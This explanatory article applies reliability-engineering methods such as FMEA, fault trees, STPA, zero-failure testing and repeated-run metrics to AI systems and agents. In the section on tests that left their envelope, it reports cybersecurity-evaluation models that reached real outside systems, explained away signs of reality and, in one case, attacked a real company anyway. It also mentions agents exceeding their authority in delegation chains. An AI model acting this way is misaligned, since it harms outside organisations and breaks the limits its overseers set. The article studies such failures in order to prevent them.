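# Reliability Engineering Applied to AI Systems: Preventing Failures, Identifying Them and Maintaining Models in Use

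## What reliability engineering is and what was borrowed from it

Reliability engineering studies whether a product or system keeps doing its intended job, for how long, and under what conditions. Reliability engineers estimate how often things fail, find out why, and change the design or maintenance to make failures rarer. The mathematics predates the profession; in the nineteenth century it mainly helped maritime and life insurers set profitable rates, according to NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the US standards agency's statistics handbook. IEEE's *Reliability Engineering* dates the formal discipline to the years after the Second World War, when military electronics kept breaking down, and traces its founding principles to a 1957 report by the Advisory Group on the Reliability of Electronic Equipment.

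Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, a short overview of safe and reliable machine learning, proposed carrying some of this over to AI. Learned systems were beginning to influence bank loans, prison terms, medical treatment and hiring, yet the people building them had no general framework for reasoning about failure. Builders of bridges and nuclear plants had one. Two years later Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, went through the 126 cases then in the AI Incident Database, a collection of news reports, and judged that 72 had to do with reliability. Of those 72, 29 involved deaths or injuries. (These are counts and not rates, since nobody knows how much use of AI lay behind them.)

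### Failure rates and the bathtub curve

In *What is Reliability?*, a NASA training presentation, Adams (2024) defines reliability as the probability that an item performs its intended function, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Somebody has to define each of these terms beforehand, including what counts as a failure. Adams gives the example of an office photocopier that might be out of toner, have cracked glass, be unable to copy in colour or be in use by a colleague. Which of these count as failures depends on what the owner needs the machine to do.

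The reliability function, R(t) = P(T > t), is the probability that an item is still working after time t, where T is the time at which it fails. It starts at 1 for an item that works when new and falls towards 0. The failure rate h(t), also known as the hazard rate, is the chance per hour that an item that has lasted until t fails in the next instant. It is given by h(t) = f(t)/R(t), where f(t) is the probability density of the failure time. NIST compares the failure rate to a speedometer reading, which may be different a moment later.

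If the failure rate is a constant λ, the probability that a unit survives to time t is R(t) = e^(−λt), and the mean time to failure is 1/λ. At λ = 0.001 per hour, the mean time to failure is 1,000 hours. A unit with that rate has a probability of e^(−0.5), about 61%, of lasting 500 hours and e^(−1), about 37%, of lasting 1,000 hours, so nearly two in three units fail before the mean time to failure. If a machine needs two such units and they fail independently, the probabilities multiply, and the machine has about a 37% chance of lasting 500 hours.

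Engineers use the mean time *between* failures for equipment that goes back into service after a repair, and they count repeated failures of one system instead of the first failures of many. AI systems in use are repairable in this sense.

A product's failure rate is seldom constant over its whole life. Plotted against age, it tends to follow a bathtub-shaped curve. The rate starts high and drops over some weeks or months as manufacturing defects surface. It then stays roughly flat for a long period, where most products spend most of their lives and where the constant-rate formula is a fair approximation. Finally, it climbs again as materials wear out. Even for hardware, this curve is only a rough guide. NIST says engineers have repeatedly found it in data on mechanical and electronic parts, but Adams calls it a "notional concept" and repeats a warning from a 2015 National Academy of Sciences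 volume that a single constant rate cannot capture how an electronic component degrades.

NIST also separates reliability from quality. Quality is the share of units that meet their specification when they ship, which NIST calls a "snapshot". Reliability is the "motion picture" of what happens to them afterwards. Most published figures for AI models are snapshots in this sense.

### Training, testing and deployment

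A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to examples, whereas a conventional program consists of rules that a programmer wrote. *Machine Learning for Reliability Engineering and Safety Applications* (Xu and Saleh, 2020) explains that in supervised learning, each example pairs inputs, called features, with a known answer, called the label. A hospital might have thousands of records in which the features are temperature, heart rate and blood results, and the label is whether the patient developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Training adjusts the function until its outputs match the labels well. The task is called classification when the label is a category and regression when it is a quantity such as blood pressure.

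A model can score well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers hold back some records from training and test the model on those. If the model does well enough, they deploy it to produce outputs about patients whose outcomes nobody yet knows.

The test score predicts performance on new patients only to the extent that they resemble the old ones. Dietterich (2025) points out in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* that learning theory offers guarantees only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. If most cases in use are of kinds that were rare in the training data, the error can be arbitrarily large. Dietterich attributes part of this problem to how developers collect data. Safety engineers begin by defining the conditions in which the system will operate, then divide them into scenarios and look for hazards in each. Machine-learning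 developers have usually gathered as much data as they could from any available source, often data collected for another purpose.

The Epic Sepsis Model, a well-known example from medicine, ran in hundreds of US hospitals. *From Algorithm to Bedside* cites a check at a large academic centre, in which the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations. Its score for telling septic patients from others was 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. According to the same article, testing on held-out data from the original source "almost always overstates" performance elsewhere, and success at one outside hospital does not guarantee success at the next.

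### What Saria and Subbaswamy took over

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, distinguish "AI for reliability", in which engineers use machine learning to maintain machines, from the "reliability of AI", where the AI system is itself the thing that may fail. AI for reliability, which includes predicting component lifetimes and spotting odd sensor readings, is the older literature, and Xu and Saleh's review belongs to it. Saria and Subbaswamy write about the reliability of AI, which is also the subject of everything that follows here.

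They took three principles from reliability engineering:

- Failure prevention: make failures less likely before the model goes into use.
- Failure identification and reliability monitoring: notice failures, and their causes, when they occur.
- Maintenance: fix or otherwise deal with them.

The tutorial paraphrases the definition of reliability in Kapur and Pecht's textbook *Reliability Engineering* but omits the end of it. As O'Reilly's *Reliability Concepts* gives it, the definition ends with "for a specified time, in its life cycle conditions". The paraphrase requires only that a system perform as intended, without failure and within specified limits. On its own, that is closer to what NIST calls quality than to reliability. The tutorial brings time back in through monitoring and maintenance, but it never specifies a period or a probability for a model.

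Most of the tutorial is about preventing failures, and it sorts their causes into four groups. The data may be inadequate, as when it includes so few people from one group that the model performs poorly for them even though its average accuracy is high. The data may also be bad, meaning that it lacks the information needed to make the prediction. The tutorial's example is attempts to predict behavioural traits from photographs of faces. The environment may also shift, as it did for a model that diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays, which did well at the hospital that supplied its training data and significantly worse at two other hospital networks. Errors in the model include wrong assumptions, such as treating neighbouring places as unrelated data points, and fragility, where a change to an image too small for a person to see makes the model replace a correct prediction with a wrong one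 made with high confidence.

The last item on the list is poor reporting, which, unlike the others, can cause problems even when the mathematics is correct. If developers do not record what a model is for, someone will eventually use it for something else. Other researchers had begun to propose documentation for datasets and models, and Saria and Subbaswamy wanted it to include reliability criteria, such as which shifts in environment the developers had considered.

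This is also why Saria and Subbaswamy chose the word "reliability" over "robustness". Robust machine learning was already a field, but they counted robustness as only one part of reliability. They thought the term too narrow, partly because of its ties to robust statistics and partly because it leaves out failures like misuse after poor reporting. The objection is fair, since a face-reading model could resist every tampered image and still be useless for judging character. They also treated privacy, fairness and transparency as separate from reliability.

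To identify failures, they mainly suggested judging each output as it appears and rejecting those that look untrustworthy. They called maintenance "a largely open area" and gave it one paragraph, mostly questions about how to tell when a model needs updating, how to update it without losing what it had learned, and how to avoid feedback loops when a model's decisions shape its later training data. They also pointed to technical debt, the maintenance work that builds up in software. Saria presented the topic to a workshop the same year in *Safe and Reliable Machine Learning* (2019), with the subtitle "Preventing and Identifying Failures", which omits maintenance.

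The tutorial organizes existing methods and lists gaps, but reports no experiments of its own. It covers only supervised learning. It refers readers elsewhere for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and does not cover chatbots or agents that carry out tasks by operating other software.

### Where the analogy strains

In *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, Lin and Zhang (2025) list wear-out, fatigue and corrosion as characteristic problems of physical assets, and data drift as the characteristic problem of conventional AI. Data drift means that the inputs gradually stop looking like the training data. This affects a model because it depends on the data as it was "at the time of training", as *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* puts it. The model itself is a set of stored numbers that do not change with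 age, although the computers underneath do age, and Lin and Zhang note that a silent memory error can corrupt those numbers.

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* illustrates the size of the effect with a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and applied unchanged to patients from 2017–2019. In every 100 admissions, 11 of them with sepsis, the model missed one more case than it would have in the earlier period and raised 7 more false alarms among the 89 patients without sepsis.

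A decline in a model's performance is not always as easy to recognise as a crack in a beam. The University of Michigan paused its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, because nurses reported too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* offers two explanations. The new disease may have changed the mix of patients and made the model less accurate. But more than a quarter of people in hospital with COVID-19 in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so correct alerts could also have overwhelmed the staff.

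Connected software is another source of decay. Pan and colleagues describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model presents it as current and a technician follows it, so the outcome is wrong even though no single component has broken.

Hours are a poor measure of a model's life if age does it no harm. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025), which accompanies a repository of AI failure data, states that failure in many AI systems "is not easily defined in terms of time". Hong and colleagues suggest counting calls to the algorithm instead, or miles for a self-driving car. They also treat the training data as part of the environment, so an object that never appeared in it lies outside the conditions the system was intended for, as a flood might for an electric motor.

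Repairing a model also differs from repairing a machine. Retraining produces a different function, which may give wrong answers to inputs that the old one handled correctly, whereas a new bearing returns a pump to its original design. Pan and colleagues therefore count a change of model, prompt, policy or tool as a repair, and insist that engineers retest whatever the change affects, because the earlier evidence may no longer hold. Every update risks a new period of early failures, like the one at the start of the bathtub curve.

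Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that methods from hardware safety do not suit AI at all. Hardware failure rates describe random events, such as radiation upsetting a component. Software failures are systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause in the design and recur until somebody changes it. In Khlaaf's view, measuring a failure rate does not help uncover that cause. Khlaaf also objects to failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a table of the ways a system can fail, because it deals with defects in parts and misses failures that arise from the system as a whole. Pan and colleagues keep both the rates and the tables, provided that engineers redefine stress, repair and exposure (the amount of use over which they count failures).

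Khlaaf is right about the model but seems too pessimistic about the failure rate. Even if a model always gets the same inputs wrong, its operator cannot predict when it will fail, because nobody knows which input will come next. A failure rate can therefore be measured, but it depends on the users as well as the model, so a rate measured at one hospital cannot be applied to another with different patients. Copies of a model also share their faults. Two pumps from one production line wear out at different times, whereas two copies of a model are likely to fail on the same input, so multiplying their reliabilities as if they were independent gives the wrong answer. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

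Both sides want developers to state an operating envelope, meaning the users, inputs, tools and conditions for which they claim the system works. This is feasible for a sepsis model. Dietterich notes that no such definition exists for general-purpose AI outside narrow applications, and without one the "given conditions" in the definition of reliability are unspecified. The intended function is also harder to define. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if it rests on invalid reasoning, and they count it as a success when a system recognises a gap in its reasoning and passes the case to a person.

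A system can also meet its specification every time and still do harm. Khlaaf gives the example of an automated car whose specification requires it to move into the correct lane before a turn. The car could do this every time and still force other drivers to brake hard. To prevent that, it needs a separate safety requirement that limits how sharply it may make anyone else slow down, speed up or swerve.

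## Listing possible failures before release

Preventing failures starts with writing down what counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, the operating conditions it covers and evidence. If a company says its model is 99% reliable, a buyer can't interpret that figure without knowing which mistakes the company counted, for which users and tasks, and how it measured them.

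The definition of failure has to cover unacceptable methods as well as wrong results. An agent that books the right flight after opening a private file without permission has failed. In the operating envelope, developers should record how far they expect conditions to drift and which attacks they expect. The evidence comes from tests before release and records of use afterwards.

Pan and colleagues want engineers to put all this into a reliability case before they give a system more autonomy. A reliability case is a written argument for the reliability claim, and it also states when the claim will need fresh evidence. Their example covers self-driving cars on test in California. The intended function is driving on public roads under the state's testing rules, and the envelope is four companies' cars on those roads between December 2017 and November 2019. A failure is a disengagement, meaning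 that the car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues warn against adding crashes, which are rarer, to disengagements. They also acknowledge that counting disengagements misses any dangerous driving that nobody interrupted. These definitions let readers see that a fall in failures per mile does not refer to crashes or to roads in another state.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Once engineers have defined failure, they can list the ways in which it might come about. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe FMEA as a divide-and-conquer method, with a history that includes the space shuttle and American nuclear plants. A team can apply it to a whole system such as a bicycle, to a component such as the tyre, or to a process such as putting the bicycle together. The steps are:

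1. List everything the system or process has to do.
2. For each function, list the ways it could go wrong. These are the failure modes.
3. Write down the effect of each failure mode and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Write down the cause and score how often it is likely to occur, again from 1 to 10.
5. Write down how anyone would notice the failure, and score how hard it is to detect.
6. Multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number, or RPN.
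7. Choose actions, starting with the failure modes that have the highest numbers, and then score again.

Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, worked through an example for a hospital. They borrowed the procedure from radiotherapy, where clinics already treat patients safely with very complicated machines that can break in many ways. An occurrence score of 1 means the failure happens in fewer than 0.01% of cases, and a 10 means more than 5%. Severity runs from no effect to catastrophe. The detection score rises with the chance that the failure goes unnoticed, from below 1 in 10,000 for a score of 1 to above 1 in 5 for a 10.

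In their example, a clinic takes a scan, a model marks suspected tumours on it, and a physician reads the result and decides on treatment. The first row below is their entry for a model that is not robust. The second is for an agent with access to a company's database. O, S and D stand for occurrence, severity and difficulty of detection.

| Function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | O | S | D | RPN | Controls |
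|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark suspected tumours on a scan | Misses a tumour | Model is not robust to variation in the images | Wrong treatment decision | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 | Review by a physician; regular in-house tests that include corrupted images |
| Delete duplicate customer records | Deletes records that the company needs | Unclear instructions; mistaken target; excessive permissions | Permanent loss of data | 1–10 | 9 | 5 | 45–450 | Minimum permissions; independent check of each action; human confirmation; a way to undo it |

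Mercolli and colleagues gave the imaging model an occurrence score of only 3 because nobody in the clinic is likely to craft images to fool it. They gave it a detection score of 10 because they knew nothing about the model's robustness and assumed the worst. On the first pass, they ignored existing safeguards to avoid biasing the scores. A hardware failure scored 1 × 5 × 1 = 5, since it is rare and easy to detect, and an unsuitable input scored 2 × 5 × 3 = 30. They warn other clinics not to copy these scores, which are for a generic workflow.

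Pan and colleagues have a similar table for AI, with causes, warning signs and controls but no scores. The causes and controls in the agent row come from their entry on unsafe actions. The row's severity and detection scores are only illustrative, and its occurrence score is left open because hardly anyone could fill it in honestly. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), there was not yet much data on real-world failures of agents, and in September 2026 Pan and colleagues were still asking for a collection of field records that included exposure. Without such data, the occurrence score is a guess, and depending on that guess, deleting the wrong records is either a minor worry or the most urgent item in the table. A company that runs a FRACAS, the loop from recorded failures to checked repairs, could eventually base the score on a count of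 its failures.

Even with good data, the RPN would be a crude measure. Mercolli and colleagues ask whether it makes sense to multiply the three scores at all. In their own table, a miscommunication that leads to the wrong treatment has the maximum severity of 10 but an RPN of only 20, so it ranks below the unsuitable input, whose severity is 5. The scale also has many gaps, because the product of three whole numbers from 1 to 10 can take only 120 different values between 1 and 1,000, with none between 900 and 1,000. It seems safer to look at every failure with a high severity, whatever its RPN.

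Severity is also hard to score consistently. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates agent failures by how many people they could harm, whether the harm is reversible, how much autonomy the agent had at the time, and whether anyone could detect the failure beforehand. The paper presents its ratings as judgements, not measured risks. A team that used these criteria to score severity in an ordinary FMEA would count detection twice, because FMEA already scores it separately.

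In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), Boston, Hanson and colleagues, most of whom work for the company Reins AI, tried severity classes on an early version of an agentic system that checks accounting documents for an audit. They took four classes from a US military safety standard, ranging from catastrophic, where the whole process loses its integrity and should stop, to negligible. Over 220 runs on synthetic documents, their monitors produced 10,210 findings in the second-lowest class and 243 in the second-highest. Fixed rules sent only the 243 to people for review, which cut their workload by a factor of 43, measured in findings.

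That is a large saving, but it does not show that the rules picked the right findings. The researchers had planted errors in some of the documents, but their monitors could not distinguish those documents from clean ones because faults in how the system's parts fitted together masked the planted errors. Boston and colleagues sensibly conclude that teams should repair such faults first. Because the system still had these faults, the trial provides little evidence of how well severity classes work on a finished system.

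### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with one bad outcome, which engineers call the top event, and works down to its possible causes, whereas FMEA works up from individual faults to their effects. *JFTA-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces the fault tree method to Bell Laboratories in 1962. The tree's branches join at gates. An OR gate means that any one cause is enough to produce the event above it, and an AND gate means that all of the causes have to occur together.

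Mercolli and colleagues drew a fault tree for the same clinic, with a patient receiving the wrong treatment as the top event. Either bad input or a bad model can cause a faulty output, so an OR gate joins these two causes. A faulty output leads to a wrong prescription only if the physicians also miss the error, so an AND gate joins those two events. The clinic could therefore concentrate its checks on the physicians' review. If that review lowered the detection score from 10 to 2, the RPN would fall from 240 to 48 without any change to the model. Mercolli and colleagues still prefer several barriers to one.

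Engineers can assign probabilities to the branches. If a model misses a tumour in 2% of scans and physicians overlook 10% of the tumours it misses, both fail in 0.2% of scans. The 10% must be measured on physicians who have seen the model's output, because they may look less carefully at an area the model left unmarked. Pan and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, among the causes of failure. A miss rate measured on physicians who read scans without the model could make the calculated probability at the AND gate too low.

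### Four levels of failure

An FMEA for an AI system can easily become a list of the model's errors. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels, only one of which covers the model and its technical surroundings.

| Level | What can go wrong | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|
| Component | A wrong prediction, an invented source, misplaced confidence, a broken connection to other software | Validation, source checks, monitoring for drift |
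| Operational loop | The agent picks the wrong tool, relies on outdated memory, skips a check, retries endlessly or asks for help too late | Automatic checks between steps, managed memory, rules for handing over to a person |
| Agentic conduct | The agent exceeds its authority or breaks rules on honesty, privacy or oversight | Minimum permissions, independent approval of actions, an off switch |
| Network and governance | Errors spread between agents, facts disappear in handoffs, agents repeat one another's mistakes | Independent verification, preserving disagreement, automatic cut-offs |

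Pan and colleagues place two well-known cases mainly at the component level. An Air Canada chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and a Deloitte Australia report for the government contained nonexistent references and an invented quotation from a court. The Deloitte case also looks like a governance failure, since apparently nobody checked the references before the report went out. Pan and colleagues accept that one incident can span several levels.

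Failures in an agent's operational loop are easy to confuse with failures in its conduct. If an agent emails a customer list to an outside supplier, its loop failed if it skipped a confirmation step, and its conduct failed if it had no authority to share the list, even if it ran every step in the right order. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, with permitted tools, forbidden actions and conditions for stopping, while giving it no more access than untrusted software. A separate program that the agent cannot overrule should enforce the limits.

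Failures in a network of agents can occur even when its main results improve. In recent experiments that Pan and colleagues cite, some teams of agents committed more violations of authority as tasks passed down longer chains of delegation, even though they completed more of the work. An engineer who measured only completed tasks would have judged the longer chains better.

### Tests that left their envelope

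In July 2026 several AI developers discovered that they had been running systems outside their documented operating conditions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concerns exercises in which a model has to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions described the setting as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. In a few runs the models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three outside organisations.

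Neither company had noticed the incidents. Anthropic found them by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a separate escape. It later found a fourth incident, from January. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had also reached the internet in Irregular's tests through a misconfiguration.

According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, such events occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. On the hospital scale, that rate gets the lowest occurrence score, 1. Even with scores of 10 for both severity and detection, the RPN would be 100, less than half that of the imaging model that misses tumours. A team that addressed failures strictly in order of RPN would have left this one for later.

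The models' behaviour also contributed to the incidents. Anthropic's longer investigation found that the models tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their task recklessly. One model recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, while another stopped when it realised its surroundings were real. In September, after this investigation, Anthropic withdrew its initial description of the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. When Anthropic recreated the worst case in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

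A fault tree would join the open connection and the model carrying on with an AND gate, meaning that the failure requires both. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, and checking a network connection is far easier than retraining a model. None of the four prompts stated which systems the model was allowed to attack, which was another gap in the envelope.

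A separate case at the UK's AI Security Institute shows that partial instructions may not be enough either. The institute had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the wider internet. The institute counted 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, and considers the missing instruction a possible contributing cause.

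An envelope can also go out of date even if nobody changes the system. Irregular had invented a company name for one exercise and believed no such company existed, but the name matched a real website. New websites appear all the time, so Irregular now plans to recheck its exercises before every run. Pan and colleagues' table has a row for test containment failures, with controls such as verifying targets and isolating the system automatically. But they wrote that row after the incidents, so it doesn't show that an FMEA, which lists only the failures its writers think of, would have caught them.

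### Datasheets and model cards

Saria and Subbaswamy list poor reporting among the causes of failure. It is a failure of the envelope, because the user does not know what the envelope is, even though the developer does. They note that documentation standards are much stricter in transport and pharmaceuticals than in machine learning. Datasheets for datasets and model cards for trained models were new proposals when they wrote. Both state the intended use, how the developers made the dataset or model, and any ethical concerns.

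In their tutorial, Saria and Subbaswamy propose adding reliability criteria to a model's documentation. These would cover the shifts in environment that developers had considered, any certificates of robustness (mathematical limits on how badly a worst-case disturbance could affect the model), and the results of any formal checks on how the model treats particular inputs. Saria and Subbaswamy regard such guarantees as promises that should be written down. They do not say who should decide what the documents must contain or who should enforce it.

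The detection score of 10 in the hospital example was an assumption. With proper documentation of the model's robustness, the hospital might have justified a lower score. Mercolli and colleagues therefore want vendors to publish which kinds of disturbance they tested against and the results, and ideally to share the risk assessments behind their regulatory approvals. They do not expect vendors to disclose their products in full.

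More recent documents still have large gaps. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that leading developers' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops and expert forecasts but described no systematic method for identifying hazards. The 2026 incidents exposed other gaps. Irregular responded by promising a clearer process for recording each test's setup and assumptions and agreeing them with its customers. Anthropic publishes a long system card with each major model, and earlier cards had described milder forms of the same biased reasoning and recklessness. Its checks before release did not reveal anything this severe, because Anthropic had never tested a model on an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

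### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, argues that preventing failures is not enough to make a system safe. As *RL-STPA* (2026) summarises her position, accidents result from inadequate control over a complex system, not from chains of failed components. A system can cause harm even when every part works as designed. Khlaaf's automated car, for example, obeys its lane rule but forces other drivers to brake. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), an AI system might likewise operate "exactly as it was trained" and still lead to a hazard.

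Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. It begins with the losses people want to avoid and the hazards, or dangerous system states, that could lead to them. The analysts then draw a diagram of who or what controls what, including the feedback each controller receives. They ask how each control action could be unsafe if it is not taken, is taken wrongly, or comes at the wrong time. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe action and write constraints to prevent it.

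A sepsis alert shows the difference from FMEA. The loss is a death from sepsis, and the hazard is a patient whose sepsis is untreated. The model controls the nurse's attention through its alerts, and the nurse controls whether a doctor comes. One unsafe action is not calling the doctor after a correct alert. The nurse might not call because the previous thirty alerts were false, even if the model's false-alarm rate was within its specification and the nurse was following the ward's rules for setting priorities. An FMEA of the model would list false alarms, probably with a low severity, since a single one does little harm. But many false alarms can lead the nurse to disregard a correct alert, so the constraint might be a limit on alerts per shift.

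STPA can also produce constraints on the envelope itself. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) gives one for advanced AI. If a model turns out to be more capable or autonomous than its safeguards allow for, the operator's system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen them or restrict the model to uses that the existing safeguards cover.

There is little evidence that either method makes AI systems safer. In 2022, Rismani and colleagues described FMEA and STPA to 30 practitioners at six technology companies and asked for their first reactions. The researchers concluded that both methods could give useful structure to work on social and ethical risks but would be hard to fit into such a fast-moving industry. This conclusion rests on opinions about methods the practitioners had just seen, not on results from using them. In an earlier study that Rismani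 and colleagues cite, Martelaro and colleagues conducted eight interviews and concluded that existing hazard-analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts, which is why companies mainly use it where lives are at stake, as in aviation. Trained models are also hard to represent in STPA's diagrams. *RL-STPA* has to reinterpret the steps for systems that learn by trial and error, because their control rules come from training rather than from an engineer.

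Reliability engineers can reply that they need not define failure so narrowly. Pan and colleagues already count unauthorised actions, failed handoffs and weak oversight as failures, and three of their four levels lie beyond the individual component. A hospital could likewise define failure as a patient with sepsis going untreated for an hour, whatever the reason, so that the ignored alert would count.

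A wider definition of failure answers much of Leveson's objection, but only for harms somebody has already thought of. Working through the control diagram might reveal that nurses will stop responding to alerts, which a wider definition would not. STPA does not estimate how likely each hazard is, so a hospital with a small budget cannot use it to decide which of fifty hazards to deal with first. A team could sensibly use STPA to find the interactions that belong in its definition of failure, and then count how often they occur.

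## Measuring how reliable an AI system is

Most AI benchmarks report average accuracy, the share of attempts that a system gets right. Two customer-service agents could both score 60%, even if one always succeeds on the same 60% of requests and fails on the rest, while the other has a 60% chance of success on every request. A company could learn which requests the first agent handles and send it only those, but no such rule would make the second agent safe to use. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use this kind of comparison in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* to argue that accuracy alone cannot show how an agent will behave in use.

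Accuracy also doesn't reflect how severe the failures were or how much the system was used. Even a perfect score means little without the number of trials.

### The zero-failure test

If a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials on average would pass 100 in a row about 90% of the time, so passing 100 in a row is weak evidence that a system fails less often than that.

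To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, a tester needs a run so long that a system with failure probability p would have at most a 5% chance of passing it. That means (1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a failure (ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = −2.9957 / −0.0010005, rounded up). The number of trials needed is roughly 3/p, where p is the failure probability to be ruled out. A limit of 1 in 100 takes 299 trials without a failure, and 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. If the test plan allows one failure, the 1-in-1,000 claim needs about 4,740 trials.

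The amount of testing required rises quickly for dangerous systems. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the same arithmetic, demonstrating that rate through testing alone would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic error, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

The formula fails if the trials depend on one another. Suppose a tester reaches 2,995 trials by running 599 tasks five times each. If the system always does the same thing on the same task, the repeats add nothing, and the tester has only 599 independent trials. These support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 200, not 1 in 1,000.

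Agents come fairly close to this extreme. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 78% of the variation in one model's repeated scores was between tasks and 22% was between runs of the same task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a similar pattern in data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent. A shared cause, such as a faulty tool on the day of the test, could also correlate the outcomes of runs on different tasks.

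The count of failure-free trials restarts after any change to the model, the prompt or a tool, unless the developer can show that the change makes no difference. A developer who finds a failure, repairs it and reruns the same 2,995 cases still has not passed the test, because the repair was made with knowledge of those cases. To support the reliability claim, the developer needs new cases, sampled in the proportions that users will encounter.

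### Succeeding every time

An agent with a 90% chance of success on each run has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of succeeding on five runs in a row and a 12% chance of succeeding on twenty. Researchers call the chance that all k runs succeed all-of-k success, written pass^k. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which is 99.999% for the same agent over five runs. A programmer who can check five attempts and keep the best one might reasonably use pass@5. For an agent that issues refunds, pass^5 is the better measure because every attempt moves money.

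Raising an agent's average score to the fifth power gives its rate of succeeding five times out of five only if every task is equally hard for it. The erratic agent above would succeed in all five runs on 8% of requests and the predictable one on 60%, although their accuracy is the same. Evaluators therefore have to measure all-of-k success by running each task repeatedly rather than calculate it from the average.

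In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. A run counted as a success only if the company's records ended up in the right state, with no unwanted changes.

| Model | Success per run | Success on all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
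| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

If every task had been equally hard, all four figures in the last column would have been below 0.1%. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had almost the same accuracy, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every attempt at more than twice as many tasks as Kimi-K3. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once, but it could rarely be relied on to solve the same task again.

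The choice of measure can also change which model comes first. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test on programming tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit on 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on 23.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 also solved more tasks at least once in five runs, 47 against 36. But GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks on all five runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 9. Such reversals may happen mostly when models have similar scores. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests agents on building computer games, the success rate was about 31 percentage points lower when all five attempts had to succeed than when one success was enough, yet the models ranked in a similar order whether judged on all five attempts or on single attempts.

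### Failure rates during long tasks

Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to fail. METR measures an agent by its time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a person, which would be a simple explanation for METR's results. Engineers use the same constant failure rate for the flat part of the bathtub curve. It might arise if a task were a chain of subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the whole task.

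Under this model, the 50% time horizon is a half-life. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks succeeds on a quarter of two-hour tasks, because doubling the length squares the success rate. The horizon for any other success rate q is ln(q)/ln(0.5) times the half-life. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the half-life, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

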